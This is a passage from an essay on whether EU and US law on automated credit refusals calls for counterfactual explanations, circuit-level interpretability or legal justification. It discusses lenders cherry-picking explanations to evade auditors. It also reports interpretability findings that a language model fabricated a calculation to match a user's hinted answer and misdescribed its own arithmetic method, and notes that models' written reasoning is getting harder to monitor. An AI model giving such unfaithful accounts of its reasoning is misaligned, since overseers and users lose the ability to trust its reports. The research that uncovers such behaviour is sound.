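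Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the problem themselves. They trained a small network, with 40 neurons in its hidden layers and 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. They then searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With unweighted squared distances, the search barely changed the test scores and proposed absurd grade averages, including one of −1.6. With the weighted distance, it changed the test scores and not the grade averages. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28, the unweighted search proposed a grade average of 5.3, while the weighted one proposed a test score of 33.5.

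In both versions, that student also had to be white. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for leaving the model closed, since the explanation revealed a dependence on race without anyone inspecting the 941 weights. But the white students' explanations didn't mention race, although the same network had produced their predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

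### The company chooses among true answers

Usually many different changes would have produced a better result. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the output of ten counterfactual algorithms for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset, and the explanations vary widely. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. DiCE, a well-known counterfactual method, got a 5 for citing only features that influence the output but a 1 for stability, so two nearly identical applicants may receive quite different explanations. These ratings are expert judgements based on the literature, not measurements, but the low stability rating is consistent with DiCE starting its search from a random point.

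A company can exploit this variety. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she needed 10,000 more in income and two more years of work. She meets both conditions and gets the loan. Bob never mentioned that she would also have got it if she had been a man. He claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, so he should have given her that one. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation other than the one that ranks first under the provider's own criterion.

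Bob can also change the criterion afterwards. In another of their examples, a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 asks why she didn't get a loan. If the lender prefers the explanation that changes the fewest features, it tells her she would have got the loan if she earned €28,000 and were male. If it prefers the smallest total distance, it tells her she would have got the loan if she earned €26,000, had a permanent job and were a year older. Both criteria are standard, so a lender that switches to the second can hide the role of gender and still appear to follow good practice.

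Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor would notice if a simulated provider secretly avoided any explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming only to minimise the number of changes. An auditor who checked ten cases would have found nothing wrong. In 8 of the first 100 cases, the provider gave a worse explanation than its stated criterion required. Random variation also makes detection harder. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the search that avoided sensitive features found explanations with fewer changes, on average, than the unrestricted search.

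One reply is to give people several explanations, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. Hinns and colleagues would rather standardise the procedure than try to catch cheats later. The better reply is that an auditor who can test the model herself doesn't need to catch Bob hiding the answer about gender. Wachter and colleagues propose giving auditors an interface for this, so that they can change "female" to "male" and see whether the decision changes. Barocas and colleagues object that somebody who can try enough changes may be able to reconstruct the whole model, so companies will resist. That is a good reason not to offer the interface to everyone, but a weaker reason to refuse it to a data protection authority, whose staff the GDPR already binds to professional secrecy.

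This reply assumes that the file has an entry for gender that the auditor can change. A model can often infer gender, age or social class from other data, such as shopping habits, even when the file has no entry for them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recognise this and conclude that companies must be allowed to collect sensitive characteristics to test for such proxies. They also admit that some tests are hard to construct. To check whether a security system that uses photographs discriminates by gender, a tester needs a second face that differs from the first only in gender. Photographs are also a problem for the search, because an image classifier may change its answer after a change too small for people to see, and a list of the altered pixels would satisfy the formula without explaining the decision.

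### Advice for a life the lender can't see

A lender can exclude age from the search, since nobody can follow advice to be five years younger, but Barocas and colleagues show that advice about things an applicant can change may also fail. Suppose a model uses both income and time in the current job, and the lender tells an applicant that a higher income would have been enough. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, which resets their time in the job to zero, and the lender rejects them again. If they had stayed in their old job, a smaller raise might have been enough, because their time in the job would have grown too.

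Wachter and colleagues can answer that a counterfactual may change several features together, such as income and career. They can also answer that people use explanations to look for mistakes in their files. A clerk can mistype an income without changing anything else, so it makes sense for someone checking a file to change one entry and hold the rest fixed. But a better-paid job usually changes other entries too, so a letter describing a change in income alone may be a good basis for a complaint but poor advice.

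The two purposes can conflict. A lender that wants to give useful advice will leave out race and age because the applicant can't change them, but those features matter most to an applicant who suspects discrimination. Barocas and colleagues worry that people who receive only the useful advice will wrongly conclude that the outcome was under their control. One letter probably can't serve both purposes, and lenders obviously prefer to mention income rather than race or age.

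Barocas and colleagues identify four hidden assumptions in all. Two of them are that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, and that the training data can show which changes are comparable. A third is that the decision is unconnected to the rest of the person's life. An applicant may want to leave their job for one with better health insurance, and advice to stay in order to get a loan would then leave them worse off. A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but few people would want to share that information.

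The fourth is that the model is stable, has only two outcomes and always responds in the same direction. Lenders retrain their models, so a target that was right in January may be wrong by the time the applicant reaches it. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree by contract to honour the target for a certain period. Lenders also set interest rates, and the changes that would get an applicant an expensive loan may not get them a cheap one. Finally, a model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay in their job longer would do worse again if they stayed too long. The made-up bank's formula can't reverse like this, because more income always helps and more debt always hurts, but a neural network can.

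These problems with the letters are serious, but most of them are not reasons to open the model. A circuit-level account of a credit network would not show whether the applicant can get a raise by March. Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations and perhaps to have a legal duty to act in applicants' interest, and they want researchers to study what people do with the advice. None of these remedies involves the model's internals. An odd response to time in the job is partly an exception, because it is a fact about the model, but a lender could find it by trying every number of years from 0 to 40.

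### Identical outputs, different procedures

Another objection does concern the model's internals. The made-up bank and the second bank reach the same scores by different formulas. The search for counterfactuals uses only the model's output for an imagined file, f(x′), so it gives the same results for any two models whose outputs always match, whatever distance measure is used. Both banks will therefore tell the applicant that an income of 36 or a debt of 5 would have been enough. Even a complete list of counterfactuals for every possible applicant could not show which formula a bank had used.

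This matters more when the networks differ in more than arithmetic. Suppose two lenders each take 5 points off for applicants from a particular street. One lender's network uses the share of past borrowers there who defaulted. The other's estimates each applicant's ethnic origin from the address and bases the penalty on that, and the two penalties happen to be the same for every address. Both lenders tell a rejected applicant that the loan would have been approved with an address one street away. Article 22(4) of the GDPR restricts automated decisions based on certain sensitive data, including data revealing ethnic origin, so the applicant might have a legal argument against the second lender that they don't have against the first. Testers could show that both penalties hit one ethnic group harder, but they couldn't show that only the second network estimates ethnic origin.

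Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that the example is contrived. Two large networks will hardly ever agree on every possible input, and where they disagree, a tester may find the difference. If they do agree everywhere, every applicant gets the same result from both and can correct the same errors and follow the same advice. This reply works if the purpose of an explanation is to help the applicant act, but not if the applicant has a right to know how the lender used their data.

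Wachter and colleagues say in one place that counterfactuals do not attempt to convey the "logic involved" and in another that they are a minimal way to inform people about it. The difference didn't matter much at the time, since they thought they were offering more than the law required. It matters now because, after Dun & Bradstreet, a company must explain the procedure it "actually applied". On a literal reading of that phrase, the two lenders applied different procedures and owe the applicant different explanations.

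But the CJEU also rejected complex formulas and lists of every step as explanations, so "procedure" can't mean everything that happens inside the model. The court instead suggested what is in effect a counterfactual, which leaves out the internals. It would be unlikely to have chosen that example if it thought an explanation had to reveal them. For an ordinary refusal, this seems a strong argument that a well-chosen counterfactual can be enough.

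This view is weaker for the lender that estimates ethnic origin. According to the CJEU's press release, telling applicants how a change in their data would have changed the result could be an appropriate way to meet "the requirements of transparency and intelligibility", which concern how clearly a company explains itself. The press release also includes a separate requirement that people be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A letter telling an applicant that living one street away would have changed the decision is clear, but the applicant would not learn from it that the network had estimated their ethnic origin.

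Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may be insufficient where it is important to understand how a system functions, and that they don't provide the statistics needed to assess a model for racial bias. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, make a similar distinction between areas of European law. Somebody who has been denied a loan needs an explanation of that one decision, whereas product safety law is concerned with whether the whole model is safe, which a change to one person's file does little to show. Similarly, an authority investigating the two lenders could collect every letter they had sent and still not know which of them to prosecute.

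## The view that only the inside shows what was actually applied

The simplest argument for mechanistic evidence is that an authority could examine the two lenders' networks, rather than their letters, to find out which one estimates ethnic origin. The CJEU requires a controller to explain the procedure it "actually applied", and an account fitted to inputs and outputs is only a guess about that procedure, because several procedures may fit the same results. The guess can be very good. If a score falls by exactly one point for every extra thousand euros of debt in ten thousand test files, an authority can conclude that the network subtracts debt without examining its circuits. But inputs and outputs can't distinguish lenders like these two, because their penalties match at every address.

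Some models can also write explanations of their decisions. A bank could have a language model read an application, recommend a refusal and write a paragraph explaining why. That paragraph is another output of the same network, and nothing guarantees that it describes what caused the recommendation.

Defenders of this view need to claim only that some internal steps matter legally, and that someone, perhaps a court's expert, has to look inside a model to find out whether it takes them. They don't have to want a circuit diagram in every refusal letter, which the CJEU's ruling would hardly allow anyway. The remaining question is whether experts can identify those steps in practice.

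### Amodei's claim about mortgages

Dario Amodei goes further in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writing that for some applications our inability to see inside the models is "literally a legal blocker to their adoption". His example is mortgage assessments, where he says the law requires decisions to be explainable, though he doesn't name the law. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and he says in the same essay that the company will try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries that value explanations.

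The American rules are less strict than he suggests. Regulation B, which covers mortgages and other credit, requires a lender to state the principal reasons for a refusal, but not how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Even under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 circular on complex algorithms, a lender could use a model whose internal workings nobody understood, provided it could still work out the true reasons. In Europe, the CJEU suggested that a counterfactual might be enough.

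How right Amodei is probably depends on the model. A lender using a scorecard of twelve entries can compare applicants entry by entry. A language model that reads three years of bank statements and a covering letter has no such list. The lender could delete or reword passages and run the model again, but it would have to guess which passages to try. It might well be unable to give reasons it can vouch for, and then the law would indeed keep it from using the model.

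### How researchers find a circuit

The classic example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the network does something like this.

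GPT-2 small keeps a list of numbers for each word in the sentence and updates these lists in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which copy information from one word's list to another's. A head assigns the current word and the earlier ones weights that add up to 1, called its attention, and copies most from the words with the largest weights. Each layer also has a block of neurons that works on one word's list at a time.

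Wang and colleagues measured the model's final score for "Mary" as the next word minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the average gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Because the measure compares only the two names, it can help explain why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it wrote a name rather than "the" or "his".

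Their main tool was path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three different names, so that no name repeated and there was no right answer. Then they copied one head's output from the three-name run into the original run, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen target, and let the model recompute everything after the target. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank a lot, the target had depended on the head's original output.

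The search started at the output and worked backwards. Patching three heads in the late layers caused a large drop. Wang and colleagues then looked for earlier heads that influenced where those three directed their attention, and then for the heads that supplied information to those earlier heads. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of heads | What they do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | Copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output | They put 59% of their attention on the right name, on average. In a copying test, the name they read was among the five top-scoring words over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |
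| Negative Name Movers | Lower the score of the name they read | Patching them widened the gap |
| S-Inhibition heads | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name | After patching, the Name Movers paid more attention to the first "John" |
| Duplicate Token heads | Detect that a word has occurred before | In random strings of words, they attended strongly to the earlier copy |
| Induction heads | Detect the repetition by another route, through the word that followed the earlier copy | They continued repeated random strings correctly |
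| Previous Token heads | Pass information about each word to the next one, for the Induction heads to use | Patching their input to the Induction heads changed the gap |
| Backup Name Movers | Copy the name if the Name Movers are switched off | They took on this role only after the Name Movers were gone |

The network's procedure resembles the simple rule, but the rule crosses out the name "John", while the S-Inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the name and one for the position where it first appeared. The position signal has the larger effect. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal from the heads that detect repetition, the gap fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. "Avoid John" and "avoid the fourth word" give the same answer for this sentence,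 but Wang and colleagues could tell them apart by experimenting inside the network.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit. Faithfulness means that the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. To test this, they kept the circuit's 26 heads and replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. The gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

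The backup heads make this figure less reassuring than it looks. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the Name Movers, which seemed essential, the gap shrank by only 5% because other heads took over. Suppose an auditor of a credit network switches off the component that carries an applicant's address, sees the same score and concludes that the address played no part. The address may have mattered, and another component may have replaced the one she switched off.

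The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. If a researcher removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, the two should still perform about equally well, so that

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small, where F is the average gap between the two names. Suppose a model has two parts that can each do the task alone, and a circuit includes only one of them. The circuit looks perfect until someone removes that part from both. The circuit then fails, while the model carries on with the other part.

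The 26 heads passed the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. They failed when the researchers searched, head by head, for the set that would most undermine the claim. The worst set produced a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads failed this search about as badly. It was also easier to show that this circuit was incomplete by removing random sets, even though its performance was within 0.1 of the whole model's. A court that judged the two circuits only on faithfulness would therefore have preferred the smaller, less complete one.

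Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size, although some heads contributed little.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the network depends on detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. They added a sentence about Mary's good day between the trip to the store and John's gift, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. The circuit also doesn't cover everything the model does, since the researchers left the neurons intact, and switching off every block of neurons after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task at all.

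### Tracing a single output

A refused applicant wants to know about one decision, but the 26 heads account for a general skill. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, for tracing a single output of a much larger model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between the words of a prompt and the model's next word.

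The method analyses features rather than the model's neurons, because many of the neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce what the neurons do using up to 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active at any word. Putting these features in place of the neurons gives a "replacement model", which is a fairly rough substitute. In a test on a smaller model, with the easy words left out, the substitute's first choice for the next word matched the original's in half the cases.

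The researchers therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt whose output they want to explain. They fix the attention at the values it had in the original model and add error terms that make up the remaining difference, so that the output matches exactly. Suppose a substitute for the made-up bank's formula has an income feature that contributes 15 and a debt feature that contributes −6. The true score is 7, so the researchers add an error term of −2. This corrects the total, but nobody can say what the −2 stands for. It might be the rest of the penalty for debt, or a penalty for living on a particular street.

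The graph links each feature to the features and outputs it influences. The strength of a link is the activity of the source multiplied by a weight, just as an income of 30 multiplied by 0.5 adds 15 points to the bank's score. Even a short prompt may produce millions of links, so a program removes the weak ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

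Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the path through Texas, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

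This last step gives the graph its value as evidence. The corrected substitute always gives the right output for its prompt, but so would a formula that calculates the bank's score in a different order. Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the substitute's reactions to a change matched the original model's. The reactions were fairly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to be checked by experiments on the original, and an expert witness should do the same.

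Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. This is a good start for a scientist but less useful to a lender, which must give an explanation to every applicant entitled to one.

### Questions that a graph answers well

The addition example that Batson described on the Lawfare podcast comes from this research. The model was asked to add 36 and 59. One path used features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to reach a sum of roughly 92. Another used a feature that works like an entry in an addition table to combine the final 6 and 9 into a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9. But suppressing the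 final 9 gave 91, while the same logic, with two numbers ending in 6, predicts 92.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where the model described carrying the 1. They found the same features as before and no sign of the schoolbook method. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process.

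This is the type of why-question that circuit-level accounts answer best. The alternatives to the topic are other ways of computing the same output, such as carrying the 1 or remembering the whole sum, and a correct sum is compatible with all of them.

The model's method hardly matters for a sum, but it matters more in another of their cases, in which the model had to work out five times the cosine of a large number and a user said that the answer should be 4. The graph showed the model working backwards. It divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. A bank would want to know whether its model also worked backwards when a branch manager's note said that the applicant should be refused. An outside tester could discover that the answer depends on the hint by changing the hint, as Lindsey and colleagues also did. The graph also showed how the hint produced the supposed calculation.

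A medical example comes closest to a decision about a person. The prompt described a woman in her thirtieth week of pregnancy with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. According to the graph, it did so because her details had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Her pregnancy influenced these features most, followed by her blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder.

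The prompt did not contain the word "pre-eclampsia". The model inferred that category from the woman's details and used it, much as the lender's network inferred ethnic origin from an address. A counterfactual might have shown that her pregnancy affected the answer, but it would not have identified the intermediate diagnosis. This seems to me the strongest support for looking inside the model, although Lindsey and colleagues stress that it is one brief case with textbook symptoms.

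### Larger models and less handwork

The 2025 graphs couldn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the method fixed the attention in advance. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945, but the graph didn't show how it had recognised 1945 as correct. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention.

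Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who state a harmful purpose. On 129 questions with two options each, its accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1% when the researchers added a harmful intention. They found that features for harm and refusal together drew attention away from the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is a good answer to "why A rather than B?", and an opposing expert could repeat the experiment.

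Other groups can now do this work. Anthropic released its tools as open source, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. The tools first ran on models with one or two billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, taking a minute or two per graph for the largest. *ADAG* (2026) traced 10,000 arithmetic examples in a model with 8 billion parameters in about six hours, or roughly two seconds each, and also ran on a model with 32 billion.

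A graph is therefore easy to compute, and interpreting it has become the slow part. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a model that handles images as well as text, but human experts still had to derive the final circuit. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to label and group the features. The labels were useful, but the test covered only 15 reference graphs from one model, and the grouping ignored each feature's location in the network.

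Researchers may also be able to do without the substitute model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of a model's own neurons can be about as small as circuits made of learned features. A year earlier, Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse on their own measures, so the result evidently depends on the method. If Arora and colleagues are right, an expert witness would no longer have to defend a second network and its unexplained error terms under cross-examination.

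Two studies from November 2026 support them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because it responded to both a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels, but in both cases it was promoting the word "John". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined a model with 35 billion parameters and found that most neurons have a single dominant function. Using short descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the test compared passages with random text, which is much easier than distinguishing between two similar loan applications.

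Some newer methods translate a model's internal state into words without tracing a circuit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using one in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method can reveal traits of a user that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. That would interest an equality authority, but finding gender in a model's internal state doesn't establish that gender influenced a decision. Training also doesn't directly reward these methods for translating faithfully.

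### What advocates expect

Researchers have identified the steps behind some outputs of commercial language models and confirmed them by experiment. Advocates expect much more. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic aims to detect most model problems by 2027. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, understanding most neurons individually falls far short of explaining why thousands of them together produced a particular refusal.

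Two leading teams have scaled back their aim of explaining networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), away from the long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms and towards uses in current safety work. One of these uses is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. This is close to what an authority needs after a serious incident, and it doesn't require understanding the whole network.

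Lindsey also explains why such work is becoming more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators who rely on what a model writes about its own decisions will have less evidence, whether or not circuit tracing is ready to replace it.

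## The view that law asks for justification, not causes

Suppose the made-up bank sends the applicant two letters explaining its refusal. In the first, it says that a debt of 5,000 euros would have been low enough. In the second, it sets out the whole calculation. Both letters are accurate, but the applicant could still object that the rule is unfair to people who have never missed a payment, or that the law doesn't let a bank refuse people on these grounds. Neither letter would help settle those objections.

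Several legal scholars and philosophers think that neither counterfactual explanations nor circuits give people what they need to contest a decision. In their view, people need to know whether the decision-maker has a justification, meaning reasons that show the decision was right or permitted. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that her credit history was too short and her debts too high for her income. She knows why the bank made its decision, but not whether the decision was correct. The CJEU's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet gives this view some support because, as *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) points out, the court described enabling people to contest decisions as the main purpose of the right to an explanation.

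### What judges think and what they write

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the set of reasons that support it. A chemist may get an idea in a dream, but other chemists will ask about the experiments. Similarly, intuition or prejudice may influence a judge, but the written judgment has to rest on facts and legal sources, and it isn't expected to describe the activity in the judge's brain.

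Doshi-Velez and colleagues made much the same comparison to defend explanations based on inputs and outputs. Górski uses it to criticize those explanations too, because a list of weights or a counterfactual still belongs to the context of discovery, which concerns how a decision was reached. A circuit-level account would describe that context in more detail than any other method, but on this argument it still wouldn't provide the justification that the law requires.

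Górski calls the result of relying on technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". A bank complies on paper by sending the customer the output of explanation software, but the customer can do nothing with it. The evidence comes partly from studies of lawyers. When shown texts in which software had highlighted the passages that most influenced a classification, the lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlighting. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with. These findings are good evidence against sending people raw output, which the CJEU has ruled out anyway, but weaker evidence against causal explanations in general, since "you were refused because of your debt" is a causal explanation that anybody can understand.

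Górski wants the bank to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and to connect them in an argument. A Polish judge who consults an expert can't just write that the expert has decided the case, and a bank that buys a score shouldn't be able to justify its decision just by citing the score. Górski also cites European guidelines under which an organisation should explain why it considers the data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. The made-up bank would therefore have to explain why a euro of debt should count twice as much as a euro of income, and what statistics it has to support this.

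This broad reading rests mainly on the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Górski argues that an explanation must cover the significance and effects of the system's logic as well as the logic itself, and that borrowers need arguments to challenge the result. This is a reasonable account of what borrowers need, but it goes quite far as a statement of current law. Two months after Górski's paper, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people no right to learn how informative their SCHUFA scores are, and a bank could hardly justify its use of a score without that information. The directive might give borrowers more, but its rules have only just taken effect.

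*An Uninterpretable Right* (Engelfriet, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Unlike the slogan "justification, not causes", however, it holds that legal explanations presuppose both an intelligible chain of causes and a normative justification. Engelfriet argues that most machine-learning systems can't meaningfully provide either, and that counterfactuals leave a gap between a statistical inference and a legitimate decision. Technical explanations may still help auditors, but Engelfriet insists that transparency must be linked to justification and proposes a four-part framework, the "legitimacy bridge", for assessing whether an explanation is legally adequate.

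### Clear rules that nobody can evaluate

Some defenders of interpretability would reply that people have to see a rule before they can judge it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, agree, but argue that seeing the rule isn't usually enough. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people can't make sense of even with full access, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can read without understanding why they should hold. Circuit research might make a model less inscrutable, but it can't make the model's rules more intuitive.

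They discuss a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Anyone who knows a little about both illnesses can see that something is wrong. The explanation was that patients with asthma watch their breathing, so they had come to hospital earlier, and doctors had treated them faster. If the model had linked a lower risk to skin cancer instead, a doctor could not have dismissed the link as an accident of the data, but would have had no way to explain it either.

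One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. If a recruitment model gave candidates points for this, researchers might find the component responsible and measure how many points it added. A rejected candidate would still not know whether it was sensible to count their choice of browser.

People also invent plausible explanations too easily. In another well-known case, a model that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas report that while writing, they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow. The explanation would have sounded equally convincing with either animal.

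Their remedy is to examine how the developers made the model, including the options the developers rejected and the constraints they worked under. This could show the reasons for the model's rules, which are not recorded in the finished network. The AI Act requires providers to document some of this for the authorities, but not for applicants.

Scholars disagree about whether applicants should receive a justification at all. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" to mean the defence of a model as a whole. They think experts should produce it, because ordinary people can't be expected to evaluate a model's reliability. They also think the public is entitled to an assurance that someone competent has done so. Górski wants the reasons in the letter sent to each applicant. A bank could therefore satisfy Huang and Grote with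 a good validation report and still send its customers letters that Górski would call a fiction.

### Why an explanation rarely shows that a decision was wrong

The most precise version of the case against technical explanations comes from three researchers in Germany. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, hold a bank to its own standards. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with file x will repay, and let τ be the lowest probability the bank is prepared to accept. The correct decision is to approve if

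p(x) > τ

The bank doesn't know p, so it uses a model's estimate p̂. Its file x̃ may also contain mistakes. What it actually does is approve if

p̂(x̃) > τ

An applicant has good grounds to overturn a refusal if the two tests give different results. They have even better grounds if they would have repaid, though nobody can observe that at the time.

Now suppose τ is 80%. The applicant's true probability of repaying is 70%, the model estimates 72%, and the bank refuses. A neighbour with almost the same file has a true probability of 71%, but the model estimates 81%, and the bank approves. A counterfactual explanation would show the applicant that a tiny change in their file would have led to approval. They might reasonably conclude that the bank made a mistake, since such similar people should get the same answer. They would be right, because the bank should have refused the neighbour too.

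Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can show, at most, that the decision is wrong either for the applicant or for someone similar. Even that conclusion holds only if similar people should get the same decision, and sometimes they should not. Any pass mark separates some people who are nearly identical, and a lender may properly refuse someone of 17 and approve someone of 18.

They prove similar results for two other popular methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a file, records the model's output for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. A result that sounds absurd, such as a larger loan request improving an applicant's chances, shows at most that some nearby estimate is inaccurate, and an inaccurate estimate may still fall on the right side of the threshold. Anchors looks for conditions that almost guarantee the same decision for similar files.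 For the made-up bank, an income of at most 32 and a debt of at least 7 would guarantee a refusal, because the score can't exceed 9. If the applicant also has a fact in their favour that should be enough for approval, the conflict between that fact and the conditions again shows only that some nearby decision is wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues then describe three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 40 would approve the applicant while 60 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person. Unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it used, this disagreement is a serious objection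 to the decision, and the applicant can raise it without knowing how any of the models work.

Another is an error in the file, if correcting it would reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people test a limited number of alternative inputs, and Huang and Grote propose something similar. The last kind is evidence that was not among the model's inputs. A student whose work is flagged by cheating-detection software might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, which ought to change a professor's mind even if the software made the best possible use of the data it had.

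Freiesleben and colleagues didn't analyse mechanistic interpretability, but they expect it to be insufficient too. Their proofs don't carry over directly, because they concern methods that vary the inputs near a file, whereas a circuit-level account describes the computation for the applicant's own file. There is still good reason to expect the same result, because whether p̂ is close to p depends on how borrowers behave, and nobody can learn that from the network alone. A perfect circuit diagram of the neighbour's case would show how the model reached 81%, but not that the true figure was 71%.

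Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is limited to factual mistakes and sets aside ethical objections such as discrimination. A lender's estimate may be accurate but still unlawful because of the information it relies on, and in that case evidence about the model might be enough.

### Reasons for the rule

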